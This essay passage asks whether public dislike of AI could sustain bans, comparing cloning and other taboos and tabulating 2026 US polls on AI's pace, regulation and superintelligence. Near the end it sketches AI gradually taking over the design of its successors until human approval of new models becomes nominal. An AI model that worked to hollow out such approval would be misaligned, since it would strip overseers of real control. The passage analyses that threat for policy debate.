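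A respected insider can end a taboo. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet with particles, and by 2009 more than 50 papers on geoengineering were appearing each year. An emergency can also end a taboo, by making caution more harmful. About two years after covid began, one company that runs challenge trials told Clinical Trials Arena that it had "unprecedented demand" and was fully booked for a year. It had increased its beds from 24 to 43. Restraint can also end when people see others benefit, as when Brazil's farmers saw Argentines benefit from growing genetically modified soybeans.

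AI could produce all of these pressures at once. A war or a new pandemic would make governments want the most capable systems available, and a rival's sudden success would make any ban look like a disadvantage.

### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Of the features on Maas's list, only public dislike has grown, and several American surveys from 2026 measure it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026) covers a similar question that the Pew Research Center asked in February. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center 2026) covers regulation. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos 2026) describes a survey by the public affairs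 firm Bryson Gillette about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything".

| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 adults, September | Is AI in the United States developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
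| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June and July | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, September | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | Oppose 58% |

(The questions are paraphrased, except that Annenberg's is close to its exact wording.)

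Almost two thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast, whether or not the survey let them answer "not sure". Offering that option mainly reduced the share who said the pace was about right. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called the pace too fast, a smaller gap between the parties than on many issues.

Competition with China matters less to the public than to the president. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A separate Pew Research Center survey found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling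 Behind China)*, most voters who were made to choose preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. But voters give up nothing by answering that way, and opinion could change quickly if China visibly pulled ahead.

These surveys also cover only the United States. In international surveys, Chinese respondents are usually among the most optimistic about AI, so American opinion could slow American companies without putting similar pressure on the Chinese government.

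### Can people sustain a ban on something they use?

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of people who used AI many times a month or almost every day said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of those who hadn't used it. Using AI therefore seems to weaken support for regulation only slightly.

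A student may use a chatbot because her classmates do and still wish that nobody had one. People like her might support a rule that bound everyone, just as each state in an arms race might prefer a treaty.

However, support for regulation does not imply support for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. None of the questions in the table were about giving up a tool people used. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, although many Americans drank it. Smugglers supplied drinkers, and voters turned against the ban, which lasted nearly 14 years. People would probably evade a ban on existing AI too, particularly because anyone can copy an open-weight model.

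Dislike can more easily sustain limits on things people don't yet have. The Annenberg survey found that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. By contrast, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. A new data centre nearby gives people something specific to oppose, and they can block it without giving up their chatbots.

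### Restraint on one kind of AI

Bans on reproductive cloning were narrow, and the field around them kept growing. IVF clinics multiplied, and some countries allowed cloning for research. Governments might likewise let ordinary AI spread while forbidding one kind of system or one use.

A prohibition on some uses of AI could plausibly last for decades. The United States and China have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gains much by breaking that rule, because a leader who lets AI make the decision loses control of it. Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people resemble the ban on cloning, since the product disgusts most people and gives no state an advantage. Such bans will probably keep respectable companies from offering these tools, but some abuse is likely to continue because individuals can break the bans in secret.

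Lasting restraint is harder to rule out for superintelligence, because it has no users yet and a majority (58%) opposes building it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over it. More specialised systems could also serve as substitutes, as IVF did for cloning. If an AI that only designs drugs can find most of the same cures, patients have less reason to demand a superintelligent one.

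People may oppose a technology and still expect someone to build it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, but a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI. That expectation can weaken a norm of restraint, because a developer who thinks a rival will go ahead has less reason to stop.

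Superintelligence would also have the greatest military and economic value of any AI, and that value is the most important way AI differs from cloning. And it would be hard to tell when a developer had crossed the line. A doctor either transfers a cloned embryo or doesn't, but AI can take over the design of its successors one task at a time. Anthropic's models already write most of its new code, though people still direct the work. If a law required a person to approve every new model, a company could obey it while that person understood less and less of what they were approving.
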